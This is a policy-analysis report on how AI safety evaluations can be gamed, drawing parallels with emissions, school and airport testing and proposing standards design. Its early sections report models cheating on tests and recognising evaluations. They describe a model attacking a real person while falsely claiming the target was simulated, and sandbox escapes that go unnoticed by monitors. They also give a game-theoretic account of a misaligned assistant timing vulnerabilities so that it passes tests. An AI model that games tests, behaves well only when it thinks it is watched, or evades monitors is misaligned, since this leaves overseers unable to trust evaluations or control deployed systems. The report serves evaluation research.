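How much cheating raises a test score depends on how many tasks a model can't solve honestly. Suppose two models each solve 60 of 100 tasks honestly. One successfully cheats on 5% of the rest and scores 62, while the other does so on 60% and scores 84. With a pass mark of 70, only the second model passes, although it is no more skilled. Gray Swan's rates can't be used directly in such a calculation, because an ordinary benchmark may offer fewer opportunities to cheat. Like any other fixed test, the tracker can also become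 a less reliable measure if developers train against its scenarios.

### Recognizing a test

Early evidence that models recognise tests was mostly individual examples. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce one from Claude 3.7, whose instructions implied that a high biology score would prevent its deployment. Its written reasoning included a plan to give some wrong answers, then a suspicion that the real test was whether it would follow instructions, and it submitted correct answers. In 2025, Kovařík and colleagues described models' scores on benchmarks of test awareness as "non-trivial but also not particularly impressive", and expected them to improve.

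By November 2026, OpenAI had measured how often six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that they did so in 57% to 83.7% of runs of one test, depending on the model, and also in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes studied from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A model can presumably recognize a test without writing that it has, and these figures would miss such cases.

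Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe than it is. *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, РБК-Украина's Russian-language report on OpenAI's research, describes how models that reasoned more than others about how they were being evaluated heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases. A model may ignore a warning that it thinks is part of a test, in which case the test would overstate the danger.

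When a model writes that it suspects a test, it may also be making an excuse for its behaviour. After one of its own tests went wrong in August 2026, AISI repeatedly told Anthropic's Mythos 5 that the target of its attack was a real person unconnected with the evaluation. The model's rate of attack didn't fall, and it justified itself by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. If the model had attacked only because it thought the target was simulated, being told otherwise should have had some effect, although it may not have believed what it was told.

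### Records that reveal less

Evaluators often read a model's actions and written reasoning to check whether it earned its score. The AISI technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. The article also reports that in the most weakly protected of AISI's simulated sandboxes (environments meant to confine a model), 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less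 than 15% for earlier models.

AISI asked the models to try to escape, so the experiment measured ability rather than inclination. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs and escaped unnoticed in about 16%. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. According to the report, models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

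Giving the monitor more text doesn't always help it catch violations. In another AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra failed to flag 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. When it could also read GPT-6 Astra's full reasoning, it missed 51%, Exame reports. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records.

### Treating an evaluation as a game

Kovařík and colleagues propose using game theory to check what a clean test result proves. In their example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and, if it never writes vulnerable code in them, uses it 10,000 times. The assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned assistant always tries to write secure code, while a misaligned one prefers to plant vulnerabilities once it is in use.

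A misaligned assistant that plants a vulnerability in a random 1% of tasks has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing. A clean result is therefore excellent evidence of alignment, provided the assistant doesn't change its behaviour because the tests exist.

Suppose instead that it can't tell tests from real use and chooses its rate, p, to plant as many vulnerabilities in use as possible. The number it can expect to plant is

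10,000 × p × (1 − p)^1000

This is largest when p is 1/1001, or about 0.1%. If the assistant can recognize every test, it can behave well until the company starts using it. The table compares the three cases, assuming that the tests detect every vulnerability.

| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing | Chance that an assistant which passed is misaligned | Vulnerable programs if used |
|---|---|---|---|
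| Fixed rate of 1% | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Best rate when it can't recognize tests | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Recognizes every test | 100% | 50% | Up to 10,000 |

Tests mainly deter an assistant that can't recognize them. If the company doubled the number of tests, a strategic assistant would plant vulnerabilities half as often and still pass 37% of the time, but it would plant about five instead of ten. If the assistant recognizes every test, adding more has no effect, and the company learns nothing from a pass.

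Kovařík and colleagues present their models as basic illustrations, and real systems are messier. The agents in the Hugging Face attack, for example, pursued a passing score with great persistence but misjudged how the scoring worked. The calculation is still useful to anyone who relies on a clean result, because it requires stating how well they think the model can recognize the test.

### Other explanations

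Some apparent cheating may be a misunderstanding. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in four scenarios and found that results were highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt. When AISI told GPT-6 Astra that anything not specifically listed was out of scope, the unsanctioned attacks described in the section on red-teaming fell substantially, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Unclear limits may therefore explain part of the original rate, although the model's reasoning often showed that it had recognized the limits it crossed.

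Researchers can rule out a misunderstanding by explicitly prohibiting the shortcut and repeating the test. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* tested four models this way on a simple sorting task. When given an impossible version, agents often cheated even when the prompt forbade it, and many acknowledged that they were being dishonest. ExploitGym's instructions also clearly stated which flaw the agents could use, but agents that reached the message board received requests from other agents and may have treated these as new instructions.

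Distribution shift can look like test recognition, because a model may do worse in real use when real tasks are longer or less familiar. OpenAI's comparison between one test and Codex has this problem, since the tasks differed as well as the setting. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need pairs of tasks that are identical except for the signs of a test. If behavior changes within the pairs, unfamiliar work can't be the reason. If it stays the same, the model may still have recognized both versions as tests, so researchers would also have to check whether it mistook the version without those signs for real use.

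The grader can also mistake an unusual honest solution for cheating or miss a well-hidden shortcut. AISI refined its automatic monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples that people had identified, but still treats its rates as lower bounds. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, which addresses false alarms but not missed cases. To estimate both errors, reviewers should examine a random sample of flagged and unflagged runs without knowing which runs were flagged.

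Asking the model is not a substitute for this. In AISI's study, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

### How exposed each format is

No study compares how exposed the formats are to this problem, so the ranking here is inferred from how they work. Scripted tests of agents seem the most exposed, because a program decides the score, the agent may be able to reach that program, and the same setting recurs often enough for models to recognise it. Publishing the scoring method adds to the risk, as the ExploitGym agents showed when they used the paper. A test that accepts only a written answer gives the model much less to exploit.

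Rotating the test items protects the answers, but it doesn't stop models from exploiting the scoring. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) took problems from LiveCodeBench, a test built on dated contest problems, and put them in a setting where agents could easily cheat, however new the problem was. New items in the same format also do little to hide from a model that it is being tested. *EvilGenie* did find that a language model judge was highly effective at detecting cheating in unambiguous cases, while extra hidden tests added little.

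Human red-teamers are harder to fool because they can change their approach, imitate an ordinary user and examine a suspicious reply. If they find a harmful response, the finding is valid even if the model suspected a test. Finding none is less conclusive, since a model may refuse a request that looks like a test and comply when the same request looks genuine. Automated red-teaming in artificial settings is more like a scripted test.

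Laboratory uplift trials are probably the hardest for a model to recognize or exploit. The model talks to real people about real work for weeks, and staff judge the result in the laboratory, where the model can't alter it. It could still give worse help if it recognized the trial, which would make U too low. A short trial in which contractors ask for a plan to acquire a weapon is much easier to recognize, and the graders judge text that the model may have largely written. Evaluators could check for deliberately poor help by asking the model the same technical questions as part of an unrelated, harmless project and having experts compare the answers without knowing which setting they came from.

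## What compliance pressure does to developers and evaluators

Campbell warned that pressure on a measure distorts the work it is meant to monitor, as well as the scores. The work can be distorted even when every score is accurate. For example, a developer that moves 30 of its 100 safety researchers onto a required test has to take them off other work.

Few AI evaluations have carried legal consequences for long, though more may soon. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to be central to the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act require of the largest online platforms. For now, most evidence on the damage compliance pressure does comes from economic theory and older tests of cars, pupils, airport security and drugs.

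### Measured and unmeasured work

Economists often explain the distortion with the multitask model, which Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. An employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. A bonus for the measured tasks makes the worker try harder, but it also shifts effort away from the unmeasured ones. Their opening example is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics expected would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

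Suppose a safety researcher at an AI company will happily work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary. Part of the job is to block the kinds of attack that appear in a required test, and the company can measure the results. The rest is to look for dangers that nobody has listed yet, and the company can't measure that. Both tasks are essential, so let the value of a week's work be

value = √(hours on the test × hours on unlisted dangers)

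On a salary, the researcher has no reason to prefer either task and will follow an instruction to spend 20 hours on each, which produces a value of 20. If the company adds a bonus for test results, the researcher works 50 hours and spends all of them on the test, because only those hours earn the bonus. The measured effort rises to two and a half times what it was, while the value of the work falls to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in a case like this contains no bonus.

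The result is less extreme if people do some of the unmeasured work for its own sake. When the company can measure the first task without error, the best reward for each unit of it is

reward = B₁ − s × B₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, and s is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. If B₁ and B₂ are both 10 and s is a half, the reward should be 5. If B₂ is 20 instead, the reward should be zero. Measurement errors lower the best reward further when the worker dislikes risk.

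Under a legal pass mark, unlike under a bonus that grows with every point, a developer that is sure to pass gains nothing from a higher score and can put its people back on other work. A developer just short of the mark has a strong reason to neglect everything else, so the distortion should be worst among developers near the mark. This is an inference from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, since they didn't study pass marks.

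### Gaming an evaluation and weakening it

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI systems, with the developer as the employer and the AI as the worker. In what they call the Goodhart regime, the AI accepts the evaluation as it is and shifts effort towards whatever it rewards. In the Campbell regime, the AI also spends effort on making the evaluation worse, for instance by producing work too complicated to check. The names are slightly confusing, because Campbell's idea of distorting a process already included shifting effort away from unmeasured work. The difference matters to a regulator because measuring more things helps in the Goodhart regime, while in the Campbell regime a capable AI might weaken the measurements faster than people can improve them.

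Their main theorem covers the Goodhart regime. It assumes that the AI divides its effort as if it gave each kind of work the following weight:

measured work: λr + (1 − λ)w

unmeasured work: (1 − λ)w

Suppose an AI's behavior depends equally on the true value of its work and the reward an evaluation gives. Two kinds of work are equally valuable, but the evaluation covers only one and rewards it at its true value. The AI then gives the unmeasured work half the weight of the measured work. If quality rises with the square root of effort, the AI puts 80% of its effort into the measured work, although an even split would be best. The measured work is 26% better than with an even split, and the unmeasured work is 37% worse.

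Wang and Huang prove that some distortion of this kind occurs whenever the evaluation influences the AI and misses something that matters. They also prove that evaluations cover a shrinking share of what matters as an AI gets more tools, unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools. If all tools interact in pairs, 10 tools give at least 55 things to check, and 100 tools give at least 5,050. Five checks per tool would cover 91% of the first list and 10% of the second. This count treats every pair of tools as equally important, which is probably too pessimistic.

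Some of the paper's other results are weaker. According to one corollary, the AI will put too little effort into a measured kind of work if the evaluation rewards it at less than its true value. The example above contradicts this. If r falls to 0.8, the AI still spends 76% of its effort on the measured work, because the other kind earns no reward. The paper also claims that distortion keeps growing as coverage shrinks, but the theorem it relies on shows only that distortion exists. The paper gives an intuition but no proof for another corollary, that broader evaluation and better-internalized values reinforce each other.

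Wang and Huang acknowledge that their whole account of the Campbell regime is conjecture. They suggest that an AI will begin to weaken its evaluation once its capability passes some threshold, because honest work brings diminishing gains. Beyond that point, a more capable AI could leave its developer worse off. They have not shown in general that there is only one such threshold, and they ran no experiments. AISI's finding that newer models are harder to monitor fits one of their assumptions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to deceive a scorer behaved much as the conjecture describes, but neither case tests whether a threshold exists.

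Companies can also weaken an evaluation, including in ways that a model can't, such as lobbying over the rules or choosing who carries it out. Carmakers have long gamed evaluations in both ways.

### Car emissions and fixed tests

In Europe's old fuel test, a driver took a car through a fixed series of speeds on a treadmill. For about a decade the rating informed buyers, but no EU law limited it. In 2007 the EU announced limits on the average rating of the cars each company sold, with fines from 2012. Several countries also began to tax cars by this rating.

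Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the ratings with data from 24 million fuel station visits by 266,000 drivers, mostly of company cars in the Netherlands. Cars released between 1998 and 2006 used 12% to 20% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory. By 2014 the gap had reached almost 55%, and about 65% of the apparent improvement since the rules arrived was false. The gap grew by 34 to 46 percentage points, depending on how they controlled for factors such as the car's age and model. The rules affected all companies at once, so the study had no unaffected group for comparison, but the timing of the increase is consistent with the rules being the cause, and the gap grew for all ten brands with the most data.

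Much of this required no fraud. Media and industry accounts describe companies taping over seams, removing side mirrors and overinflating tires before tests. The companies also paid the laboratories that ran the tests.

In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, car buyers gained on balance from carmakers' gaming. It misled them about fuel costs, but it also made the rules cheaper to meet, and the resulting lower prices outweighed the buyers' mistakes. The people harmed by the emissions lost out. Customers of an AI company that games a hazard test might likewise get a better product sooner while the public bears the risk, so a regulator can't rely on customers to complain. In the simulations, the rules roughly tripled what a single company gained by gaming while its rivals stayed honest.

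The EU began to replace the test in 2017 with one closer to normal driving. The research group ICCT estimated from German drivers' reports that this cut the gap from 33% to 8% for cars registered in 2018. Then the gap began to grow again. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, used data from about 8 million cars with the fuel meters that the EU now requires in new cars. By this measure, the gap was 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for 2023, compared with 11% to 12% in drivers' reports. Over a slightly longer period, official and real emissions changed as follows.

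| Average CO₂ emissions of new cars, 2018 to 2023 | Official | On the road (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| All cars | −28% | −15% |
| Without zero-emission cars | −16% | −1% |

The reform did less for plug-in hybrids, because the official calculation assumes that people drive them on electricity far more than they do. Those registered in 2024 emitted 145 grams of CO₂ per kilometer, compared with an official figure of 24, according to a campaign group's analysis reported in The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*. The EU plans to correct the calculation in 2027, but carmakers are lobbying it to cancel the correction. This resembles the Campbell regime, because they are trying to keep a measure inaccurate.

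A fixed AI benchmark resembles the old laboratory fuel test. The procedure is public, and companies can adjust whatever the rules leave open, which for AI developers includes prompts and scaffolds. But drivers eventually learn a car's true fuel consumption from how much fuel they buy, and no comparable record exists for a model's dangerous capabilities. The gap between tested and actual fuel consumption also took years to open, whereas an AI developer may release several models in one year. Finally, a car recognizes a test only if engineers have programmed it to, as Volkswagen's did, so investigators can look for the code, but a model may recognize a test without any such code.

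### School tests and rotating sets

An education authority can change the questions or even the whole test, but teachers will then prepare pupils for the new one. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large American school district where test scores had serious consequences. When the district switched to a different test, third-graders' mathematics scores fell by about half a school year and then recovered over the next few years. The researchers then gave the old test to a later group of pupils, who were unfamiliar with it. These pupils scored about half a year lower than pupils had when the district still used that test. Much of the recovery therefore seems to have come from practice for the new test.

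In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues used a national test to check the results of the test Texas used to judge its schools. Fourth-graders in Texas improved more in mathematics on the national test than pupils elsewhere, so some of the progress was real. But they improved even more on the state test.

The Texas result was controversial. The researchers worked for RAND, and another RAND team had recently celebrated the state's gains on the same national test (Education Next, *RAND versus RAND*). In *What do Klein et al. tell us about test scores in Texas?*, Toenjes (2005) objected that the 20 schools Klein and colleagues examined separately were unrepresentative of the nearly 3,000 Texas schools with fifth-graders, but that criticism doesn't affect the statewide comparison.

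Chicago provides evidence that teaching itself changed. According to Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, the city stopped promoting pupils automatically and required those in the third, sixth and eighth grades to reach minimum standards. The economist Brian Jacob found that mathematics and reading scores then rose sharply, but that younger pupils did no better on a low-stakes state exam. As the multitask model predicts, teachers also shifted effort away from science and social studies, which didn't count.

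The main lesson for AI is that the effects of practice persist when the questions change, as the experiments with equally practised models also found. But researchers could estimate score inflation in Texas from averages because it had thousands of schools, whereas a regulator of leading AI models has only a handful of developers to compare. Each class of pupils also has to prepare from scratch, while a developer can reuse its practice material to train every later model.

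### Airport inspections and red-teaming

Inspectors test airport security by sending people through checkpoints with hidden mock weapons or explosives. The screeners don't know which passengers are testers, so they can't make a special effort with them. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security had got through in 67 of 70 attempts. That sample is small, but if the attempts were typical and independent, it rules out a detection rate above about 12%. The agency in charge retrained its staff, but when inspectors tried again in 2017, they still got through about 80% of the time, ABC reported.

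The figures were leaked, and the two rounds may have differed in difficulty, so the improvement from about 95% to 80% is only a rough guide to what the retraining achieved. The airport case still shows how useful it is to let inspectors choose the time and method. In most AI red-teaming, the developer knows who is attacking and when, and often sets the scope.

Covert testing of AI would have some advantages over covert testing of airports. A red team could use ordinary customer accounts, and a developer can fix every copy of a model at once instead of retraining tens of thousands of screeners. But a model may recognize a test from the style of a request, because its training data includes text about AI evaluations, whereas a screener can usually judge only from the passenger in front of them. Covert testers would therefore have to disguise their tests from the model as well as from the company.

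### Clinical trials and uplift trials

In medicine, trial registration is meant to prevent outcome switching by requiring researchers to state their main outcome publicly before they see the results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when registration had become normal, only 2 did. Other things also changed, including the quality of ordinary care, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

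Registration also didn't stop researchers from switching outcomes. Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared the outcomes reported for 67 trials in five leading medical journals with those the researchers had promised to measure. In 58 trials, the article left out promised outcomes or added new ones without properly saying so. Because the plans were on record, outsiders could at least detect the changes.

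Of these four comparisons, this one fits its AI counterpart most closely, because an uplift trial is itself a randomized trial with a choice of outcomes. But registration was designed for companies and researchers who hope to find an effect, and it wouldn't stop an AI developer from planning a trial too small to find one. Medical researchers also have more time to repeat each other's trials, because a drug stays the same for decades, while the models in an uplift trial may be obsolete before another team can repeat it.

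### Signs of the same pressures in AI

Selective reporting can make a model look better even when every published number is accurate. Suppose a developer compares its model with an equally good rival on 20 benchmarks. Its model will lead on about ten by chance, and if the developer publishes only those ten, the model will appear better at everything. In one well-documented case, Meta tested 27 private versions on LMArena before choosing what to publish. Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has left out results from uplift trials. The six developers without a reported trial in the Future of Life Institute's comparison may have run none or kept the results private. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. These cases show that developers can report selectively, but not how often they do.

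Safety benchmarks may also reward the wrong work. Eriksson and colleagues cite evidence that scores on them correlate strongly with general capability, which creates a risk of "safetywashing", or presenting progress in capability as progress on safety. If the correlation were 0.9, differences in capability would account for 81% of the variation in safety scores. A developer could then meet a safety target just by training a more capable model, and would have little reason to fund safety research that the benchmark doesn't reward. The correlation doesn't make the scores wrong, since more capable models may be safer in some ways, such as by making fewer factual mistakes. But a high score is poor evidence that the developer worked specifically on safety.

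Evaluators are under pressure too. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for outside audits and place the best current practice at the lowest, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company says. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which isn't yet feasible. They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking the ones the company selected.

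The small number of leading developers makes financial dependence worse. An evaluator with four clients that pay equal fees loses a quarter of its income if one leaves, and may be unable to replace it. A government institute doesn't need the fees, but it may still need a developer's goodwill to see a model before release. Brundage and colleagues describe these incentives without measuring their effect on findings, and several of them work for organizations that assess AI systems. METR and AISI have both published embarrassing findings about developers that gave them access, so dependence doesn't always stop an evaluator from publishing such findings. It could still influence which questions an evaluator asks, and readers of the final report would have no way to tell.

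### When a target produces real improvement

Diesel cars provide the best case for measured targets. For a long time, new diesels emitted more nitrogen oxides on the road even as the legal limits became stricter, according to TU Dresden (2025). The EU then added a road test, with portable instruments attached to the car. The laboratory limit was 80 milligrams per kilometer. Under the phase-in described by ICCT (2016), the road test allowed 168 milligrams (2.1 times the limit) from September 2017 and 120 milligrams (1.5 times) from January 2020.

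In *Detected or not?*, Yang, Rushton and Tate analyzed 359,502 roadside measurements of passenger cars from 2021 to 2023. They estimated the instruments' detection limit using readings from electric cars and petrol hybrids, which should emit almost no nitrogen oxides. The newest diesels had become so clean that many of their readings fell below this limit, and the instruments could no longer measure their emissions reliably.

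Carmakers therefore made large, real cuts in nitrogen oxides, while many of their reported cuts in CO₂ were not real. One likely reason is that the road test measured something very close to what regulators cared about. The technology also differed, because carmakers could remove nitrogen oxides with existing exhaust treatment, whereas a combustion engine emits less CO₂ only if it burns less fuel. A better test of an AI model may likewise achieve little if developers don't know how to fix the problem it reveals.

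Even the flawed targets did some good. About a third of the improvement in fuel ratings was real, and so was part of the progress in Texas. The multitask model can represent this with a negative s, which means that measured work makes unmeasured work easier. If each unit of tested work adds a fifth of a unit of untested work, and both are worth 10, the best reward rises from 10 to 12. A developer that builds a better monitor to pass a jailbreak test may also block attacks that the test leaves out, whereas training a model to fail 200 public questions about weapons makes nothing else safer.

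## Designing standards around the way each format fails

Hardly any AI rule now in force names a particular test. The main texts require developers to evaluate their models well and justify their conclusions, but leave most of the method to them. This keeps a single public benchmark from becoming the target, but gives a developer that wants a reassuring result many ways to get one.

### What the current texts require

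The most detailed text is the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers of the most advanced models can choose to sign the Code as a way of meeting their duties under the AI Act. The chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations that suit the risk, including some open-ended testing for unexpected behavior. It lists benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies only as examples.

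The chapter is stricter about testing conditions. Evaluators must elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could and minimize the risk of sandbagging. Developers set their own risk tiers, which must be measurable, and add a safety margin. Before release, they send the EU's AI Office a report arguing that the risks are acceptable and listing the conditions under which that argument would fail. They must normally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months.

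Independent outside evaluators must also take part, unless the developer can't find qualified ones or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already on the market. This second exemption, the closest the chapter comes to a pass mark, requires the new model to score no higher than the older one on light-weight benchmarks of general and hazardous capability. A developer that wants to avoid outside evaluation therefore has a reason to want low scores on these benchmarks, and scores on light-weight tests are probably the easiest to lower.

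The exemption also allows minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk. It isn't clear whether an exempted model can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, ten increases of one point each could add up to ten points without an outside evaluator examining any of the models. The developer must also know of no other reason to think the risk has materially increased, but that condition gives little protection against a gradual increase that nobody has noticed.

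The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Following the Code doesn't give developers a presumption of conformity, under which authorities assume a company complies unless someone shows otherwise. Only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, can create that presumption. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month.

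The European Commission did request standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, in May 2023. The request covers ten areas, including accuracy and robustness, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The only harmonised standard so far, EN 18286, concerns quality management and took legal effect on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. Companies that follow it gain a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the EU AI Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Article 17 covers how a company manages quality, so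 a company might satisfy it while using a poor test that it documents well.

The rules for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, whether or not the other standards are ready. To save time, the standards bodies decided that a draft could skip its formal vote after a favorable public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version. Companies could therefore be using a measure before anyone dealt with an objection that it was easy to game. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that she asked the Commission in November 2026 to make the drafting more transparent.

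International guidance on testing is also unfinished. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI as still under development in July 2026. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft's voluntary practices cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. A guide from a network of government AI institutes, NAAIMES (2026), leaves out red-teaming, tests of agents and the interpretation of results. Regulators most need help with interpretation, because an accurate score can still support a false conclusion.

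California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and to summarize their assessments when they release a new model. Developers must disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to use any or to run any particular test.

### Margins for regressional error

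A regulator can reduce regressional error by using a longer test, and allow for the rest by adding a margin to the pass mark. In the software test example, a 100-item test had a standard error of 5 points. If all of that error comes from the choice of items, using 400 items would halve it. The table shows the score a regulator must require to be 95% sure that a model's skill is at least 70, and how often good models would reach that score.

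| Items | Required score | Chance that a model of skill 75 passes | Chance that a model of skill 80 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84.2 | 3% | 20% |
| 400 | 75.5 | 42% | 96% |
| 1,600 | 72.4 | 98% | Over 99% |

On the short test, the margin protects the public by failing most of the good models, so developers with good models would have a reason to pay for a longer test. NIST has also published statistical methods for estimating how a model would do on the wider population of questions that a benchmark samples. When NIST tried them on 22 models and three benchmarks, the methods in many cases gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques do.

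A second, independent measure helps with rare, very large errors. In the earlier example, where one model in a thousand had exploited a flaw in the scoring program, those models made up about 85% of the ones that scored 90 or more. If the regulator requires 90 on each of two tests whose scoring programs fail independently, that share drops to about 4%. If the tests share a scoring program or a judge, one flaw could defeat both.

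Rules for testing dangerous capabilities should put the burden of uncertainty on the developer. A rule that accepts "no significant uplift" rewards small trials. Requiring the upper end of the 95% confidence interval to be below some limit would instead count against them. The Active Site trial found no uplift, but its interval for the risk ratio extended to 2.62, so it wouldn't satisfy a rule that required evidence of less than a doubling. Similarly, a rule for red-teaming could require about 1,000 independent attempts with no successes, enough to rule out success rates above 0.3%.

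### Limits on where a test is valid

A standard can guard against extremal effects by stating the range in which each test is valid. For a fixed test, this would be a range of scores. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified suggests that no more than about 84% of the benchmark's tasks are sound, so a standard could treat all scores above 80% as "at least 80%" and require a harder test to compare models that score that high. For red-teaming, the range could be the attackers' skill and time, and for an uplift trial, the models and kinds of user included.

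Somebody has to establish that range before the test becomes a target. Reviewers could check a random sample of all items, including those that models already get right, which OpenAI's audit of Verified left out. If they find no faults in 60 items, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the items are faulty.

A standard also needs a rule for retiring tests. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if its best models are statistically inseparable and close to its ceiling. They call it stagnated if the scores are bunched at a lower level, because a new kind of model could spread them out again. They admit that the two are often hard to tell apart, since reliable estimates of a benchmark's ceiling are rare. Checking the benchmark's items would provide such an estimate.

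On a hazard test, saturation at the top means all the leading models have the dangerous knowledge. A rule that simply retired the test would remove a requirement just when the danger was clearest. Until a replacement exists, the regulator should treat every new model as having exceeded the limit.

### Custody of the items and the Ladder algorithm

Standards should control who sees the test items to guard against causal Goodhart. NIST has begun testing models on blind data in a voluntary program, starting with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety (Defense One, 2026). The EU Code forbids developers to store or analyze the inputs and outputs of outside evaluations without the evaluators' permission, which helps protect the questions when a model runs on the developer's servers.

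Evaluators can check for leaks by comparing a model's scores on old and new items of equal difficulty. When scores are around 75%, they need about 360 items of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a leak that raises scores by 8 points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A small check that finds no leak is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

Even a perfectly hidden test leaks some information through its scores. For example, one entrant reached 79% on a 500-question test by combining random lists of answers. In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder algorithm to prevent this.

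1. Choose a step size, η, and a starting score, R.
2. Score each submission privately.
3. If the new score beats R by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η, announce it and make it the new R.
4. Otherwise, announce the old R again.

Suppose R starts at 50%, the score expected from guessing, and η is 5 points. A random list has about a 1.1% chance of scoring above 55%, so the entrant will probably see one improvement in the first hundred or so attempts. The next list has to beat 60%, which a random list does about three times in a million. The entrant almost certainly gets no further, and can't combine the other lists without knowing which ones scored above 50%, which the replies don't show. The entrant ends up with about 55% instead of 79%.

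Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the announced best score is, with high probability, at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

for k submissions and n questions, even if the entrant uses every reply to design the next submission. Raising k from 500 to 50,000 on a 500-question test increases this bound by only about 11%. The reason is that R can rise at most ten times between 50% and 100%, so even thousands of replies reveal little.

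A developer whose model improves by 3 points would learn nothing from such a leaderboard, which makes it less useful for research. The developer could also get around the Ladder by submitting under many names, each starting again from 50%, so the rule has to count submissions from affiliated companies together. The Ladder doesn't prevent practice on similar questions, so a standard also needs to give every model equal practice before the test.

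### Random selection and penalties for concealment

A developer can't prepare as well for a test that somebody else chooses at random after the model is finished. Suppose there are ten suitable tests and the developer has secretly prepared for three. If the developer picks the test, it will pass. If the regulator draws one at random, there is a 30% chance that the developer has prepared for it, and if the regulator draws two, the chance that it has prepared for both is under 7%. The developer should give the regulator a digital fingerprint of the final version before the draw, so that it can't change the model afterwards. Testing only that version also removes the roughly 9-point advantage of submitting the best of 20.

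The regulator could also choose evaluators by lot. If one in four is lenient, a developer that shops around will find the lenient one, but a random draw will pick it only a quarter of the time. An evaluator's place on the list shouldn't depend on developers' goodwill either. The EU Code usefully limits how long developers can delay publication of findings by researchers who study a model after its release, normally to 30 business days.

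The Code also requires developers to send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This makes it harder to show only flattering examples, but if a model cheats in 10% of runs, there is a 59% chance that none of the five samples will include cheating. The AI Office can ask for more, and 30 samples would reduce that chance to about 4%.

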